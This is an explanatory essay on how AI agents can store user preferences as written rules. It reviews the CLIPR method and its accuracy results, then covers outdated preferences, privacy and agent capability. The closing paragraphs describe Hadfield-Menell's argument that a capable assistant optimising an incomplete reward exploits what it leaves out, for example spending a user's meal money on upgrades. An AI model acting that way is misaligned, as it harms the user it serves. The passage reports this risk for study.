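An agent can save its user from repeating answers by storing them in a form that still applies when the options change. For example, "she booked the flight with a stop" is of little use when fares change, but "avoiding the stop is worth less than £80 to her" is useful whenever the nonstop flight costs at least £80 more.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that stores preferences as short written rules. CLIPR gives a language model about ten examples of the tasks it will face. The model looks for differences between the options, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks about those that the conversation hasn't yet covered. After at most ten questions, it writes rules such as "Always prioritize healthy food options over indulgent/unhealthy alternatives".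 This is a loose form of selective learning, because the model asks only about differences that appear in the examples.

An adaptive version monitors how often the agent chooses what the user wanted. If accuracy falls well below its usual level, the model may ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well on the tasks since the last change. The table compares accuracy on three sets of ambiguous household requests, averaged over five language models:

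| Method | Kitchen tasks | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 50.2% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Examples with the right choices marked | 82.4% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Open questions, answers kept as a conversation (GATE) | 62.3% | 31.4% | 58.8% |
| Feedback on its choices (CIPHER) | 71.7% | 42.1% | 58.4% |
| CLIPR, fixed rules | 82.6% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| CLIPR, adaptive | 84.6% | 42.5% | 67.1% |

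In the kitchen, past choices alone were almost as useful as CLIPR's rules. They did not help with fetching objects, where the user had a ranking within each of ten categories and a few choices could reveal only part of it. Adapting the rules improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and for tidying, CLIPR was hardly more accurate than CIPHER. It had a clearer advantage in computation, where Hyk and Saisubramanian report that it made up to 94% fewer calls to the language model than CIPHER. One language model could often use rules that another had learned, sometimes more accurately than its own, so a user could take her rules to a new assistant.

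In another test of the adaptive version, 30 people answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. The adaptive version chose correctly in 84.0% of familiar situations, compared with 69.5% for GATE and 61.4% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations, the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and the difference from GATE was not statistically significant. Some of the unfamiliar situations had nothing to do with kitchens, but all of them tested the same seven kinds of preference. The study shows that people's answers can apply to new tasks, but it does not show that the method works when a new task depends on a preference it never asked about.

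### When stored preferences go out of date

Hyk and Saisubramanian acknowledge that CLIPR treats preferences as relatively stable. In their study, they held each participant's preferences fixed so that changes of mind would not affect the comparison. In another test, the adaptive version started with rules that contradicted the user's preferences. It improved significantly, but by less than when it started with no rules, so badly outdated rules may be harder to recover from than a lack of rules.

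CLIPR's safeguards may also handle real changes in a user's preferences badly. Suppose a user has made 100 requests for meals since the agent last changed its rules, and she gave up meat before the last 20. The old rules fit the first 80 requests and the new ones fit the last 20, so the agent would reject the new rules. It could miss slow changes altogether. If accuracy is normally about 85% and varies by about 5 points, the agent looks for a problem only when accuracy falls below 77.5%, and its estimate of normal accuracy shifts as her tastes do. A designer could reduce both problems by giving recent requests more weight. The agent also has to find out whether its choices were right, and if the user regularly has to tell it, she is still answering questions.

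Whether the agent should ask again depends on how likely the old answer is to be wrong. Suppose a question takes £5 worth of the user's time, and acting on an outdated answer would lose her £40 on average. The agent should ask again once the chance that her preference has changed exceeds 12.5%. With a 3% chance of change each month, that takes about five months. A new job or a new baby is a reason to ask sooner. Even a recent answer may not apply in different circumstances, since someone who would spend £80 of her employer's money to avoid a stop may not spend £80 of her own on a family holiday.

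Stored preferences are also personal data. In one of Hyk and Saisubramanian's examples, a user asked about snacks says she is on a diet. The agent can follow the rule about healthy food without storing the reason, and anyone who later reads the rules would then learn less about her. But the diet will probably end, and knowing about it would help the agent judge when the rule may stop applying. Instead of the reason, the agent could store a date on which to ask her again.

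Selective learning limits this problem by collecting less information, though asking about situations that may never arise collects more. Even a few answers can be revealing. For example, a user who would pay an enormous sum to avoid a stop may have a medical condition. Users should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored, which is easier with a short list of rules than with a reward model that has millions of parameters.

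### Whether a more capable agent has more to learn

An agent that can do more may need to know more about its user. If an assistant can only choose between two flights, and the hotel is the same either way, it doesn't need to know whether its user cares about the view from her room. If it can also change the hotel, the view may matter, and if it can move her meetings, her relations with her colleagues may matter too.

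But extra options can also make preferences irrelevant. If the assistant finds a nonstop flight for only £10 extra, it no longer needs to know how much she dislikes the stop. An option to cancel without charge makes a wrong guess less harmful, though it doesn't settle what she wants. A more capable agent may also infer more from the same answers. So greater capability doesn't always increase the number of relevant preferences, although an agent that can change more of the world will probably encounter more situations that nobody thought to ask about.

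Hadfield-Menell is concerned with the harm that missing preferences cause, however many are missing. He expects more capable systems to increase this harm because people will use them where more is at stake, and because they are better at exploiting any difference between the stated goal and the intended one. Suppose a user gives her assistant £1,000 for a holiday. Its reward function reflects how she values flights and hotel rooms, but gives no value to money left over for meals. An assistant that can compare only three packages might happen to leave £200. One with the same reward function that can search every combination will probably spend that £200 on a slightly better seat and a slightly larger room, leaving her nothing for meals.

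Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens because the things included and the things left out compete for the same resources, as the hotel room and the meals do. It matters that the description is fixed, because one of the two remedies he identifies in theory is to keep updating the objective. The other is to limit how much the agent changes the world. An agent that stops learning once it has found the best policy for today's options is safe only while those options stay much the same. If it gains new abilities, it has to work out again which preferences are relevant. The user can't answer questions any faster than before, so the agent's defaults for what it hasn't learned will matter more.
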